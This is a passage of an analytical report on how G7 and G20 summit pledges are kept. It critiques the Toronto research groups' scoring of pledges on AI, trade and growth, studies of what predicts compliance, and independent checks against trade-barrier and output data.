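Adding three newer scores hardly changes the average, which is then 91 percent. The Apulia analysts scored one AI pledge at 94 percent, and the Kananaskis analysts scored two at 88 percent each, one on helping small firms adopt AI and one on using it in energy systems.

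The comparison with 78 percent is more misleading, because that figure covers the G7's whole history and recent scores are high on almost every subject. Members scored 94 percent on the Cornwall AI pledge and 90 percent on all the pledges assessed from that summit. The corresponding figures are 100 and 96 percent for Hiroshima, and 94 and 92 percent for Apulia. AI pledges did slightly better than others from the same summits, except at Kananaskis, where the gap was eight points. The record for digital policy as a whole is weaker. Nancy Scott, legal adviser to the G7 Research Group, gives an average of 74 percent for the 22 digital pledges the group has assessed.

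None of the pledges scored so far was about government bodies that test AI systems. The leaders at Apulia did commit to "deepening coordination between our respective institutes and offices focused on AI". Kirton lists this among the summit's 25 AI pledges, but it was not one of the 20 priority commitments.

### How members earned their scores on the Apulia AI pledge

The AI pledge that the analysts did score at Apulia was a promise to try to make AI promote "inclusiveness and equal opportunities" at work. They drew up a list of what would count. A member needed at least four "strong actions" for +1, such as paying for research on how AI will change jobs, adding AI to school lessons, supporting job openings in AI or leading international initiatives on AI and work. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending meetings and expressing support, earned 0. A member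 would get −1 if it did less than that, cancelled relevant programmes, or promoted AI at work without doing anything for inclusion.

The rules do not measure whether opportunities became more equal, or whether a government did more than the year before. A government that regularly took four such actions a year could therefore score +1 without changing anything.

Seven of the eight members received +1, and France received 0. Much of the evidence has only a loose connection with equal opportunities at work. Rudolph and MacKellar's team listed the following, among many other items:

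- For Canada, they included the launch of the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, on the grounds that it would help anticipate changes in technological work and protect workers. Its money came from the 2024 budget, which the government had presented in April, two months before the summit.
- For Japan, they included a government video about the fishing industry, which uses AI to check the quality of tuna.
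- For Britain, they included a £5 million fund for research on AI security, run by the country's AI Security Institute.
- For the United States, they included the launch of an international network of AI safety institutes and an exercise in which three countries' institutes tested AI systems together.

These are poor evidence that a pledge about workplace inclusion was kept, though some are real achievements and the institutes may do valuable work. The 94 percent score does not measure how well the institutes function.

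The American score was a close call. All but four of the listed actions date from before Trump's inauguration. One of those four repealed Biden's main executive order on AI, a step the analyst thought would limit the government's ability to regulate the technology. Another replaced Biden-era rules on how federal agencies use AI with looser ones. Under the scoring rules, cancelling relevant policies can earn −1. The analyst decided that these steps "do not constitute reversals of inclusive AI policies" and gave weight to a new order on AI education from April 2025. This reading is defensible, but a stricter analyst could have given the United States 0 or even −1. A −1 would have lowered the overall result from 94 to 81 percent.

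The entry for Britain wrongly credits the British government with issuing the joint statement at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. As Kirton notes, Britain and the United States both rejected that statement. Britain probably took enough other actions to keep its +1.

### Would another analyst give the same score?

Each country's entry for the Apulia AI pledge was signed by one named analyst, who worked under a lead analyst and a compliance director. The entries list actions by date but do not mark which are strong or weak, so readers cannot check the count of four.

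The entries for France and Italy, written by different analysts, illustrate the problem. Italy received +1 on a record that included an AI centre for African countries and a coding event, but also the prime minister's meetings with the president of Microsoft and the crown prince of Abu Dhabi. France received 0, although it had paid towards an AI workshop expected to create about 30 jobs and planned AI training for finance ministry staff. It had also hosted the Paris summit, where one theme of the side events was the future of work, and leading summits on AI and work is a listed strong action. A second analyst might well have reversed the two scores.

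The standard test for this is to have two people score the same cases separately and publish how often they agree. Wu and Kaur's description of the method doesn't include an agreement rate.

Inconsistent scoring affects some results more than others. Moving one G7 member from 0 to +1 on one of 20 pledges changes the overall average by only 0.3 percentage points, the member's own average by 2.5 points, and the score for that pledge by six points. Random mistakes therefore mostly cancel out in a summit's overall average, but they can greatly affect the score for a single pledge or an average of only four pledges.

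Mistakes that go in the same direction do not cancel out. When analysts look for a fixed number of actions, a member's score tends to rise over time, because new announcements add to the list and old ones stay on it. The average score rose between the interim and final reports for each of the last six G7 summits. Some of that increase is real progress, but some may come from analysts having more months to find four actions.

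Relying on public sources could also bias the scores. Governments that announce a lot in English are easier to assess, while for French, German and Japanese sources the Apulia analysts often relied on Google Translate. Britain, the European Union and Canada, which all publish extensively in English, took the top three places at Kananaskis and also lead Scott's ranking for digital pledges. Japan came last at Kananaskis. The United States does not fit this pattern, and the three leaders may just comply more, so the bias is only a possibility, which the groups could test.

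### Do vague pledges score better?

Analysts can accept more actions as evidence of compliance when a pledge is loosely worded. All eight members scored +1 at Kananaskis for "taking actions that support biological diversity and restore nature", which almost any conservation programme would satisfy. The lowest score, 31 percent, went to a promise to develop a roadmap for critical minerals markets with a set of minimum standards. That pledge required an identifiable document, and no member received full marks. At Apulia, all eight scored +1 for reiterating their commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine, which measures their support for the goal rather than progress towards it.

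Precise pledges can also score well. At Apulia, the leaders promised to make about $50 billion in loans available to Ukraine by the end of the year, and every member fully complied. That pledge's 100 percent score is much more informative than the same score for biodiversity.

The research groups have known about this problem since at least 2000, when *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000) proposed a five-point scale of ambition based partly on whether a pledge changed the status quo or only maintained it. The groups did not include such a scale in their main scores, and the manual describes systematic grading of this kind as very time-consuming.

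In March 2026, Kirton added a quicker method to the Global Governance Program's manual. It classifies pledges by their verbs. Pledges to "adopt", "build" or "promote" something count as ambitious because they suggest that members will do more than before, while pledges to "continue", "support" or "develop a roadmap" count as unambitious. By this measure, 93 percent of the pledges at the first G7 summit in 1975 were ambitious, compared with 51 percent in 1996 and 60 percent of the priority commitments in 2025.

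Kirton then halves the compliance score of every unambitious pledge. For Kananaskis, using the interim results from December 2025, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The 12 ambitious pledges averaged 78 percent.
2. The eight unambitious ones averaged about 70 percent, which halving reduces to 35 percent.
3. The adjusted total is 0.6 × 78 + 0.4 × 35 = 61 percent, compared with 75 percent before the adjustment.

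A lower figure is reasonable if the aim is to give less credit for easy promises, though the choice of one half is arbitrary. But Kirton then describes the 35 percent as the members' actual compliance with unambitious pledges, and finds it paradoxical that they kept the harder promises so much more often. Most of that gap comes from the halving, and without it the difference is about eight points.

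Even an eight-point lead for ambitious pledges is surprising, since we would expect easy pledges to do better. Verbs may be a poor guide to difficulty. "Promote" counts as ambitious, though a government can promote something with a speech. The minerals roadmap counts as unambitious but had the worst result of all. A better test would compare each pledge with what members were already doing, as Downs and colleagues recommend for treaties, but this would take far more work than sorting verbs.

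### The missing baseline, and the groups' replies

Analysts count what members do from the day after the summit. This avoids one weakness of the nuclear counts, which included work that countries such as Chile had finished before their leaders arrived. But it does not separate new efforts from old plans that went ahead after the summit. Funding for the Canadian institute, for example, was in place before the leaders met at Apulia. The rule can also work against a government that did everything necessary the month before a summit and has little left to show afterward.

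The manual argues that summit pledges are serious because leaders would not spend so much time on these texts, or risk their reputations, if they did not intend to comply. It adds that the long negotiations confirm that leaders are willing and able to comply. This is a fair reason to expect high compliance, but the selection argument of Downs and colleagues also predicts it, so a high score is consistent with both explanations.

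The groups have better answers to other criticisms. They publish the evidence for each score, often at length (the Apulia report has 816 pages), so outsiders can find errors like the one about Britain. They invite corrections and will change a score when new information appears. They warn that a −1 does not prove unwillingness, because some policies take several years to take effect. The G7 group states that the reports receive no direct funding and that it keeps the work separate from its sponsored conferences. Because the method has changed little since 1996, readers can compare members on the same pledge.

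The scores are most useful for that last kind of comparison. All members face the same wording, scoring rules and deadline, so vague language and easy targets affect their scores similarly. The fall in the American score on the Apulia pledges is therefore informative, even if nobody can say exactly what 95 or 75 percent compliance means.

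## Statistical studies of which summit pledges are kept

Since the early 1990s, researchers have looked for common features among the summit pledges that governments keep. Many wanted to give officials practical advice, such as whether to write a deadline into a summit text or hold a ministers' meeting on the same subject.

### Economic promises, 1975–1989

In 1992, the economists von Furstenberg and Daniels, in *Can You Trust G-7 Promises?*, scored 209 pledges from the first 15 G7 summits. They used only pledges that they could check against figures, mostly economic statistics such as inflation or the budget deficit. Each score is the change a country achieved divided by the change it promised:

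score = (actual value − starting value) ÷ (promised value − starting value)

A country that promises to raise its growth rate from 3 to 5 percent scores 0.5 if growth reaches 4 percent and −0.5 if it falls to 2 percent. Scores above 1 count as 1, and those below −1 count as −1.

The average score was 0.317, so governments delivered roughly a third of what they promised. If the pledges had been unrelated to what happened afterward, the average would probably have been within 0.14 of zero, so the pledges had some value as predictions. Britain scored highest at 0.41 and France lowest at 0.24, but each had fewer than 25 pledges, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

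An average of 0.317 looks far worse than the 70 to 90 percent that the Toronto groups report, but much of the gap comes from the scale. The Toronto formula would convert 0.317 to 66 percent.

The two methods also rank subjects differently. Macroeconomic policy has the highest Toronto scores of any G20 subject, but von Furstenberg and Daniels found an average score of only 0.22 for inflation, the subject of 84 of their 209 pledges. Toronto analysts give credit for actions, while the two economists mostly measured results, which also depend on oil prices, central banks and luck.

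A high score in this study could also come from good forecasting. A leader who expects inflation to fall can promise that it will. Von Furstenberg and Daniels wrote that they "dare not say" whether the summits had led to genuine effort or the leaders had predicted changes that were already coming.

They returned to this problem in 1993, using forecasts by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) to judge how ambitious the pledges were. Kokotsis and Daniels (1999), in *G8 Summits and Compliance*, report that the pledges were ambitious and that governments partly kept them. An outside forecast is a sensible baseline, but the OECD's forecasters may have known about the same planned policies as the leaders. The statistical test also rejected only the combined hypothesis that the pledges had no ambition and the summits had no effect, so one of the two could still be true.

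Von Furstenberg and Daniels also used their scores to check whether countries keep their own pledges better than joint ones, where each member can leave the work to others. Kokotsis and Daniels report that the average score was the same, 0.31, for the 178 single-country pledges and the 25 joint ones. A country's size made no clear difference either.

### Strong ministries and good policies

Later researchers continued this work, including Quan Li in a 2001 article on the G7's macroeconomic pledges. Ella Kokotsis, a political scientist in Toronto, looked for explanations inside governments. She studied 83 pledges on the environment and development from 1988 to 1995, but covered only Canada and the United States. On a scale from −100 to +100 percent, Canada's compliance averaged 53 percent and the United States' averaged 34 percent.

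| Subject | Pledges | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Aid to Russia | 21 | 81% |
| Debt of developing countries | 13 | 73% |
| Climate change | 34 | 34% |
| Biodiversity | 15 | −13% |

Finance ministries, which handled aid and debt, had experienced staff, regular contact with each other and strong influence in the International Monetary Fund. Environment ministries were newer and poorer, and had to work through United Nations agencies that the G7 did not control. Canada also had a permanent office to follow up summit pledges all year, while the United States had none. An American official told Kokotsis that in the United States "the energy falls off dramatically post-summit".

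These explanations are plausible and fit the managerial school's emphasis on capacity. But lending money to Russia is easier than changing how a country uses energy, so strong ministries may have had the easier pledges. Scores on environmental pledges rose in 1992, the year of the UN's Rio conference on the environment. G7 environment ministers began meeting regularly at about the same time, so their effects cannot be separated in the data.

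Kirchner (2016), in *The G20 and Global Governance*, made a simpler comparison across 19 G20 countries, using the Heritage Foundation's index of economic freedom as a rough measure of policy quality. Countries that scored well on the index in 2008 tended to comply better with G20 pledges from 2008 to 2013, but countries that complied better did not improve more on the index by 2015. Kirchner concludes that international cooperation is a symptom of good domestic policy, not a cause. A selection effect would produce the first result. The second is weaker evidence against the summits, because many G20 pledges, such as those on climate or health, have little to do with economic freedom.

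### Deadlines, money and named organisations

Kirton and his co-authors use the term "compliance catalysts" for features of a pledge that might help leaders keep it, such as a deadline, a sum of money, a named organisation to do the work, or a prominent place in the communiqué. In *Making G8 leaders deliver*, Kirton, Roudev and Sunderland (2007) tested these features on 30 health pledges made between 1996 and 2005. They used ordinary regression, which estimates the effect of each feature while holding the others in the model constant.

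Pledges with a deadline of a year or less scored 0.65 higher on the scale from −1 to +1, equivalent to about 33 percentage points. Pledges that gave the World Health Organization (WHO) a role scored 0.55 higher. Both estimates rest on very few cases:

- Four pledges had a one-year deadline. They averaged 0.77, compared with 0.41 for the other 26, a gap of 0.36. The rest of the estimated effect comes from the statistical adjustments.
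- Two pledges named the WHO. One scored 1.00 and the other 0.11, so their average was only about 0.1 above that of the rest.

The deadline effect also disappeared when Kirton and colleagues controlled for members' overall compliance each year. Naming an organisation other than the WHO was then the only feature with a detectable effect, and it was associated with lower scores. Even so, they recommended that leaders set one-year deadlines and involve the WHO.

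Research on the G20 has far more data. In *Explaining G20 and BRICS Compliance*, Larionova, Rakhmangulov and Shelepov (2016) studied 114 scored pledges out of the G20's 1,511, and 23 out of 231 from the BRICS (then Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). They looked for the combinations of catalysts and other causes that best encouraged compliance, and asked whether the groups' own monitoring helped. The 23 BRICS pledges are too few to compare many combinations, since just five yes-or-no features can combine in 32 ways.

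*Raising compliance with G20 commitments* (Kirton and Rapson, 2020) analysed 5,407 scores for individual members on 277 pledges from 2008 to 2018, adjusting for the year and the size of each economy. Pledges with a specific date scored 15 percentage points lower than others, the opposite of the result for health. Strongly worded pledges scored 12 points higher, and pledges on a subject that ministers had also met to discuss scored 4 points higher. Pledges that mentioned developing countries scored almost 10 points lower.

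Rapson and Kirton, in *AI for Global Governance*, later extended the data to 5,994 scores for the G7 and 7,940 for the G20. They report effects such as "+46%" for hosting a G20 summit. These are probably changes in the odds, because some would push the probability above 100 percent if applied to it directly. The last column of the table converts them, starting from the 54 percent of cases in which G20 members fully complied.

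| Feature of the G20 pledge | Reported effect | Implied chance of full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers met before the summit | +55% | 65% |
| Ministers met after the summit | +49% | 64% |
| The member hosted the summit | +46% | 63% |
| Strong wording | +37% | 62% |
| Period of several years | −37% | 43% |
| Specific date | −40% | 41% |
| Sum of money | −55% | 35% |

The studies therefore disagree about several catalysts. The finance and development column in the next table covers an earlier study of 46 G8 pledges, which Kirton and colleagues summarise.

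| Feature | G8 finance and development | G8 health | G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Higher scores | Higher for one year, but not after allowing for the year | Lower scores |
| Sum of money | No improvement | No clear effect | Lower scores |
| Related action by ministers | Higher scores | No effect from finance ministers | Higher scores |

Part of the conflict over deadlines may come from their length. A task due within a year fits the period that the Toronto analysts assess, whereas a member halfway through a five-year task can easily be scored as partially compliant. But a date also makes failure easier to see. Kirton and Rapson say that dates make compliance harder and that leaders may still want to include them. Removing the date from a pledge might raise its score without getting any more done.

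Strong wording may likewise only reflect leaders' plans, since they may write "we pledge" when they already intend to act and "we support" when they do not. Ministers may also choose to meet on subjects where agreement is already close. Kirton and Rapson warn against assuming that these effects are causal, but still recommend strong language and more ministerial meetings. *The Course and Causes of Compliance with G7 Climate Change Commitments* (Kirton and Cormier, 2015) also favours ministerial meetings and certain catalysts as explanations, but describes the causes of compliance as uncertain.

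### How well does the prediction model work?

Together, the features in Rapson and Kirton's regressions explain only about 7 percent of the variation in G7 compliance and 8 percent for the G20, as measured by pseudo-R², which tends to give low values. Rapson and Kirton write that much of the rest may depend on unknown factors or be purely random.

Rapson and Kirton then built a second kind of model, a random forest, which combines the predictions of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorts pledges by a series of questions about, for example, their subject, country and wording. On scores kept out of its training data, the model correctly predicted whether a member would comply in 88 percent of G7 cases and 86 percent of G20 cases. Always guessing full compliance would have been right about 62 percent of the time for the G7 and 54 percent for the G20.

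These results may exaggerate how well the model would predict compliance with a new summit's pledges. Members' scores on the same pledge tend to be similar. If the test set contained France's score on a pledge while the training data contained Germany's and Japan's, the model could have used their scores to predict France's. No such scores exist when leaders announce a new pledge. Rapson and Kirton do not say how they divided the data, so it is unclear whether this happened. A safer test would withhold all of one summit's pledges from the training data.

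The 2024 Apulia summit provides such a test. *Connecting G7 Development Performance from Apulia 2024 with Kananaskis 2025* (Kirton 2024) published Rapson's forecast in October 2024, well before the final results. The model predicted full compliance in 73 percent of cases. In Rudolph and MacKellar's final table, members earned +1, the score for full compliance, in 134 of 160 cases, or 84 percent. The forecast should be compared with this share, not with the overall compliance score of 92 percent.

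| Subject | Forecast | Result | Cases of full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 84% | 134 of 160 |
| Digital economy | 87% | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Energy | 82% | 88% | 14 of 16 |
| Environment | 82% | 100% | 8 of 8 |
| Climate change | 73% | 13% | 1 of 8 |
| Gender equality | 54% | 88% | 7 of 8 |

The forecast was very close for digital policy and far off for climate and gender. It covered all 469 Apulia pledges, but the analysts scored only 20, so part of the error may come from which ones they chose. Most subjects also had only one or two scored pledges.

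A much simpler forecast would have been more accurate overall. The share of +1 scores can never be lower than the average score on the −1 to +1 scale, and that average was 0.86 across the four summits from 2020 to 2023. A forecast of 86 percent on that basis would have missed by about two points, compared with the model's 11. The change of American president lowered compliance, which brought the result closer to the model's forecast. Without the United States, the result would have been 88 percent.

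The model also seems to distinguish poorly between pledges on the same subject. Rapson and Kirton list the 20 pledges from the 2023 G20 summit in New Delhi that the model rated most at risk. Eight are about trade, from digital trade documents to the cost of doing business. The model predicted a 30 to 40 percent chance of compliance for all eight, with the same three countries, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey, most likely to fail. These predictions are too coarse to help officials decide which trade pledge needs attention.

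### Do hosts keep their pledges better?

Rapson and Kirton estimate that hosting raises a member's chance of full compliance by about nine percentage points in the G20 and four in the G7. Recent rankings appear consistent with this, since Brazil tied for first on the pledges from its own summit in Rio and Canada came second on those from Kananaskis.

Canada is weak evidence because it scored above the G7 average at four of the five previous summits. A fairer test compares a host with its own record at other summits. The table does this for 2020 to 2024, using Rudolph and MacKellar's figures on the scale from −1 to +1.

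| Summit and host | Host's score | Average of all members | Host's lead | Its average lead at the other four summits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, United States | 0.90 | 0.92 | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| 2021, Britain | 0.91 | 0.81 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| 2022, Germany | 0.95 | 0.81 | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| 2023, Japan | 0.85 | 0.91 | −0.06 | −0.09 |
| 2024, Italy | 0.85 | 0.83 | +0.02 | −0.14 |

On average, countries scored 0.07 higher, or about three percentage points, when they hosted. This is close to the regression estimate, though Italy accounts for almost half of the difference. The United States did as well as usual when it hosted, but only because its very low score on the Apulia pledges reduced its usual average. Without that summit, it did worse than usual as host.

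Brazil scored 92 percent at Rio, when the average was 70 percent, even though its own average from 2008 to 2018 was 69 percent, slightly below the group's.

A host may try harder because its leader's reputation is at stake. But it also shapes the agenda and can steer the text towards things its ministries are already doing, which would raise its score without extra effort. The Toronto analysts may add to this advantage, because they consider what matters in the host country when choosing which pledges to score. None of the studies separates these explanations. If hosts mainly benefit from choosing the subjects, countries should score even better on pledges they write alone, as they did with house gifts at the nuclear summits.

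### More pledges or fewer?

South Africa's review of the G20 recommended a narrower agenda. In January 2026, Kirton compared the review's proposals with compliance from 2008 to 2024 and found mixed support for them. Of the review's 13 priority subjects, macroeconomic policy, finance, jobs, tax, digital policy and energy had average or better scores, while climate, food, health, development and trade scored slightly below average. For six of the priority subjects, the review wanted the G20 to work with a matching international organisation, such as the World Trade Organization for trade. Compliance on these six averaged 74 percent, compared with 71 percent for all subjects.

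Kirton concluded that the evidence on the size of the agenda favours "the more the merrier". But the link between more pledges and higher compliance depends almost entirely on macroeconomic policy, which has both the most pledges (530) and the highest compliance (81 percent). Across the 18 subjects with more than one scored pledge, the correlation between the number of pledges and compliance is about 0.25, but it falls to about −0.1 without macroeconomic policy. Development has 415 pledges and only 68 percent compliance, while terrorism has 49 pledges and 77 percent compliance.

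An earlier analysis from the Global Solutions Initiative compared summits instead of subjects. It found that average compliance with macroeconomic pledges was higher for the six G20 summits with the fewest commitments (83 percent) than for the six with the most (78 percent). Kirton and Rapson found that compliance was lowest at summits that made about 236 commitments and higher at summits that made fewer or more. Their data cover only 13 summits, so a few unusual ones could produce this pattern.

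Kirton also lists features that other analysts in the group linked to better compliance on particular subjects. They include short deadlines for climate pledges and deadlines in general for pledges to reform international financial institutions, even though dates had a negative effect across the G20 as a whole. Some of these lists rest on very little data. The infrastructure list, for example, has three features based on only nine scored pledges. When analysts test many features on so few pledges, some will seem to matter by chance.

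### What the data can support

The most consistent finding is which countries keep their pledges. Britain and Canada came top in the 1975–1989 data and still score well, as does the European Union in the later studies. This agreement is partly informative because the methods were so different. The Toronto analysts may favour governments that publish a lot in English, but von Furstenberg and Daniels relied on economic statistics, which should not have this bias.

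The large number of scores makes other results look more certain than they are. Kirton and Rapson had 5,407 scores, but whether a pledge contains a date is the same for every member, so they really had only 277 cases for that question. In Rudolph and MacKellar's table for Apulia, the correlation between members' scores on the same pledge is about 0.28. If the G20 is similar, the effective number of independent scores, *n*, is:

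*n* = 5,407 ÷ (1 + 18.5 × 0.28) ≈ 880

Here 18.5 is the average number of other members scored on each pledge. The margins of error would then be about two and a half times as wide as if every score were independent. Kirton and Rapson mention no correction for this. With one, their 15-point estimate for dates would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the 4-point effect of ministerial meetings might not be.

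The Toronto analysts also score only selected pledges, so a feature that makes those more likely to be kept may not do the same for the hundreds they leave out.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a summit's timing. Every pledge in the Toronto data comes from a summit, so there are no similar promises from other occasions to compare them with. A regression on these data can suggest which summit pledges are more likely to be kept, but not whether governments would have acted as soon, or at all, if their leaders had not met.

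Studies of financial markets come closer, because they compare prices before and after a meeting. Kirchner summarises three. Mina Baliamoune found that announcements at G7 summits from 1975 to 1992 had no effect on a range of economic and financial measures. Marco Lo Duca and Livio Stracca, writing for the European Central Bank, found no strong, consistent and lasting effect of G20 summits on markets. Marcel Fratzscher found that exchange rates did move in the direction that G7 communiqués called for, but thought that the G7 had recognised when currencies were out of line rather than caused the correction. These studies measure whether investors learned anything important from a meeting, so they could miss cases where a summit led a ministry to finish a law or open an office sooner, if investors did not care about it.

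A better test would use the dated lists of actions in the Toronto reports to look for a rush of activity before each summit. The regressions use only the final scores.

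## G20 pledges checked against trade, growth and subsidy data

The Toronto scores depend on analysts' judgements about what governments did. For three of the G20's best-known pledges, other bodies have independently counted trade barriers, estimated economic output and totalled public spending on fossil fuels. These data let us compare what governments did with what happened afterwards, which the compliance scores rarely allow.

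### The promise not to raise trade barriers

When G20 leaders first met, in November 2008, they feared that the financial crisis would set off protectionism like that of the 1930s. They promised that for 12 months they would not raise new barriers to trade or investment, impose new export restrictions, or promote exports in ways that broke the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Trade officials call this promise the standstill. In April 2009 they extended it to the end of 2010, and later renewed it. Global Trade Alert's *What Restraint*, a review of the first five years, notes that the leaders also promised to "roll back" any barriers they had put up during the crisis.

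G20 countries broke the literal terms of the standstill pledge almost at once. In its response to the April 2009 summit, the International Chamber of Commerce cited a World Bank study that found 47 new trade restrictions in 17 of the G20 countries since November 2008. Most later debate has been about how much protectionism followed, and the two main monitors have reached very different conclusions.

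At the G20 leaders' request, the WTO officially monitors members' trade measures and reports on them regularly, alongside the OECD and the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD. WTO staff collect information on each measure and ask the government concerned to verify it. Global Trade Alert, an independent project, counts any government measure that favours domestic firms over foreign rivals, including subsidies.

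*Did the protectionist dog bark* (Wolfe, 2011) compared the two sets of data, concluded that the feared wave of protectionism had not come, and gave part of the credit to existing trade institutions and the new monitoring. By contrast, *Mend It, Don't End It*, by Evenett, Akman and colleagues, found that G20 members "routinely violate" their pledge. It counted 6,842 harmful measures in Global Trade Alert's data between the first summit and March 2018, with 200 to 250 new ones each quarter. More than 6,000 were still in force.

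This disagreement is partly about the baseline. Wolfe compared the G20's behaviour with the collapse into protectionism many people had expected, while Evenett and colleagues compared it with the G20's pledge, which allowed no new barriers. Governments could have shown more restraint than in the 1930s and still broken the pledge thousands of times.

The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as protectionism. The table shows Evenett and colleagues' estimates of the share of G20 goods exports that faced each kind of measure in March 2018, and compares each kind of measure with the wording of the 2008 pledge. The shares overlap because one product can face several measures.

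| Measure | Share of G20 goods exports affected | Did the 2008 pledge rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| State incentives for rival exporters, often through the tax system | About 75% | Only if it broke WTO rules |
| Subsidies or bailouts for domestic firms | Almost 19% | Not explicitly |
| Higher import tariffs | Just under 9% | Yes |
| Anti-dumping and similar duties | Under 2% | Disputed |
| Any harmful measure | Over 80% | |
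| Any measure not related to exports | 30% | |

The headline figure of 80 percent therefore consists largely of export incentives, which the pledge covered only in part. Evenett and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers disagree about which of these incentives are legal, but reply that this makes no difference to a firm competing with subsidised rivals. That is a good reason to worry about the incentives, but governments did not break the pledge by offering incentives it didn't cover. Domestic subsidies are also a borderline case, because the leaders had promised only to minimise the harm that their stimulus spending did to trade, which is much weaker than a ban. Evenett and colleagues recommended widening the pledge to all discriminatory measures, with a few accepted exceptions.

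The WTO's figures were too low. Its early reports concentrated on import and export restrictions and anti-dumping duties, which together make up a minority of the measures in Global Trade Alert's database. The WTO also did not revise old totals to include measures that became public months or years later, as many do. Its counts were low partly because it relied on information from the governments it was monitoring. In 2017 several G20 members sent only partial replies, often long after the deadline, and the WTO stopped reporting on general subsidies because so many governments would not cooperate.

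Neither monitor can observe what would have happened without the pledge, but Global Trade Alert has compared G20 members with mid-sized trading nations that had never taken it. According to a VoxEU article on its 2013 report, the G20 members resisted protectionism less well. The comparison is rough, since G20 members have bigger budgets and more industries to protect, and probably publish more about what they do. Even so, it gives no sign that the pledge restrained them.

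The choice of monitor has mattered less in recent years because the official figures are now high too. Global Trade Alert (2020) found that 1,067 of the 1,371 trade measures that G20 members took in the first ten months of 2020 harmed their trading partners, 24 percent more than in 2019. The WTO's *Trade-facilitating measures help offset rise in new G20 trade restrictions* (2026) reports that import restrictions introduced since 2009 and still in force covered $4.5 trillion of G20 imports, or 29.6 percent, in June 2026. New import measures in 2025 affected 19.1 percent of G20 imports, the highest annual figure on record.

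These latest measures are hard to call breaches of the 2008 promise, because the leaders had largely stopped renewing it. At their 2018 summit they could not agree on any major trade issue except WTO reform, and in 2020 they said only that they would "strive" to keep markets open.

Trade has held up much better than the pledge. The World Bank's *Global trade growth in 2026*, a column from December 2026, forecasts that world trade will grow by 4.6 percent this year, largely because of demand for goods used in AI. Demand for computer chips would have raised trade whatever leaders had promised in 2008, so this growth is poor evidence that they kept the standstill pledge, even if the pledge was meant to keep trade flowing. Compliance scores are an equally poor guide to how trade fared.

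### What the Research Group made of the standstill

The Toronto analysts have scored the trade pledge or something close to it several times, with results that differ widely.

| Pledge | Score |
|---|---|
| G20, 2008: no new export restrictions | 90% |
| G20, 2008: anti-protectionism | 40% |
| G8, 2009: standstill | 11% |
| G20, 2013: anti-protectionism | 33% |
| G20, 2020: strive to keep markets open | 56% |

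The 90 percent figure comes from Marchyshyn's *G20 Performance on Trade*, written for the 2018 summit. Marchyshyn's update a year later gave the lowest trade scores as "–20%" for 2008 and "–35%" for 2013. The group's usual percentage scale has no negative values, so these are almost certainly averages on the scale from −1 to +1, and the table converts them. The two results for 2008 probably cover different parts of the pledge, but neither article explains the difference.

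The 11 percent score also needs a correction. In 2009 the G8 made nearly the same promise as the G20 had, and the G8 Research Group's *2009 Interim Compliance Report* (2010) gave Japan +1 and the other eight members −1. The report prints the average as +0.67, but those scores average −0.78.

That assessment is the closest to Global Trade Alert's verdict. A member that has promised to raise no trade barriers breaks the promise by raising one, and nearly all of them did. The G20 Research Group's *2020 G20 Riyadh Summit Final Compliance Report* (2021) assessed a looser promise and gave 13 of 17 members the middle score of 0. The resulting 56 percent score mostly means that governments took some steps to open trade and others to restrict it, as they do every year.

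### The Brisbane growth strategies

In February 2014, G20 finance ministers set a target of raising the group's output within five years to 2 percent above the level the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had forecast in October 2013. Each member brought a growth strategy to the leaders' summit in Brisbane that November, listing national measures that would contribute to the target. Together the strategies contained more than 1,000 measures. They are the G20's closest equivalent to the house gifts at the Nuclear Security Summits, because each government chose and worded its own promises.

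G20 members seem to have promised more as the summit approached. The Lowy Institute's *G20 Monitor* reports that the measures they had submitted by September would have raised output by 1.8 percent, according to the IMF and OECD. By the summit two months later, the estimate had risen to 2.1 percent, just above the target. However, ministries may not have been keen to carry out any measures they added just to reach the target.

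The IMF and OECD counted only new measures. They excluded any that were already in the 2013 summit commitments, included in the IMF's October 2013 forecast, or well advanced by September 2013. This rule guards against the selection effect better than anything in the nuclear counts or the Toronto scores, though a government could still get credit for a reform it had planned privately if forecasters didn't already expect it.

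They then estimated the gain in output in three steps:

1. The OECD judged how far each reform would change a country's policies, for example by making it easier for new firms to enter a market. From past experience, it estimated how much such a change raises productivity or the number of people in work.
2. The IMF put these estimates into a model of the G20 economies, together with the planned spending on infrastructure.
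3. The model added the knock-on effects. Higher productivity leads firms to invest more, wages and employment rise, and households and firms buy more from other countries, whose output rises too.

Every step adds uncertainty, and the two organisations acknowledged that it was high. The result is also a forecast of what the reforms would do if they worked like similar past reforms, not a measurement of growth.

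The IMF and OECD, working with the World Bank, reviewed progress each year. They checked more than 350 "key commitments" out of the 1,000 and counted a measure as implemented once a government had passed the law or taken the administrative steps needed.

| Review | Brisbane key commitments fully implemented | Estimated gain in G20 output by 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | 49% | 0.8% |
| August 2016 | 55% | About 1.0%, including measures from the 2015 summit |
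| Spring 2017 | 61% | About 1.2%, including measures from the 2015 and 2016 summits |

The IMF and OECD's *Quantifying the Implementation of G-20 Members' Growth Strategies* (2015) found that governments had completed almost half of the measures but secured little more than a third of the promised gain. Several large countries were behind, and many of the completed measures were small. A count of pledges gives a minor change in licensing rules the same weight as a major tax reform, so the count overstates progress whenever governments make the minor changes first.

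The Brisbane rates are close to those for the harder pledges from the nuclear summits. About 21 months after Brisbane, governments had implemented 55 percent of the key commitments. About 22 months after the first nuclear summit, they had completed 52 percent of the pledges on treaties, materials and reactors. The subjects have little in common, but in both cases governments chose their own tasks, many of which needed new laws or long technical work. For such pledges, it may be more realistic to expect half to be done after two years than the 80 or 90 percent that people often quote for house gifts.

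The IMF and OECD's 2016 review, *Quantifying the Implementation and Impact of G-20 Members' Growth Strategies*, classed another 43 percent of the Brisbane measures as in progress and only 2 percent as having made little or no progress. The Toronto scale gives half marks for work in progress, so these results would score about 77 percent. This is similar to the Research Group's 81 percent average for macroeconomic pledges, but that average covers much more than Brisbane, so it cannot confirm the result.

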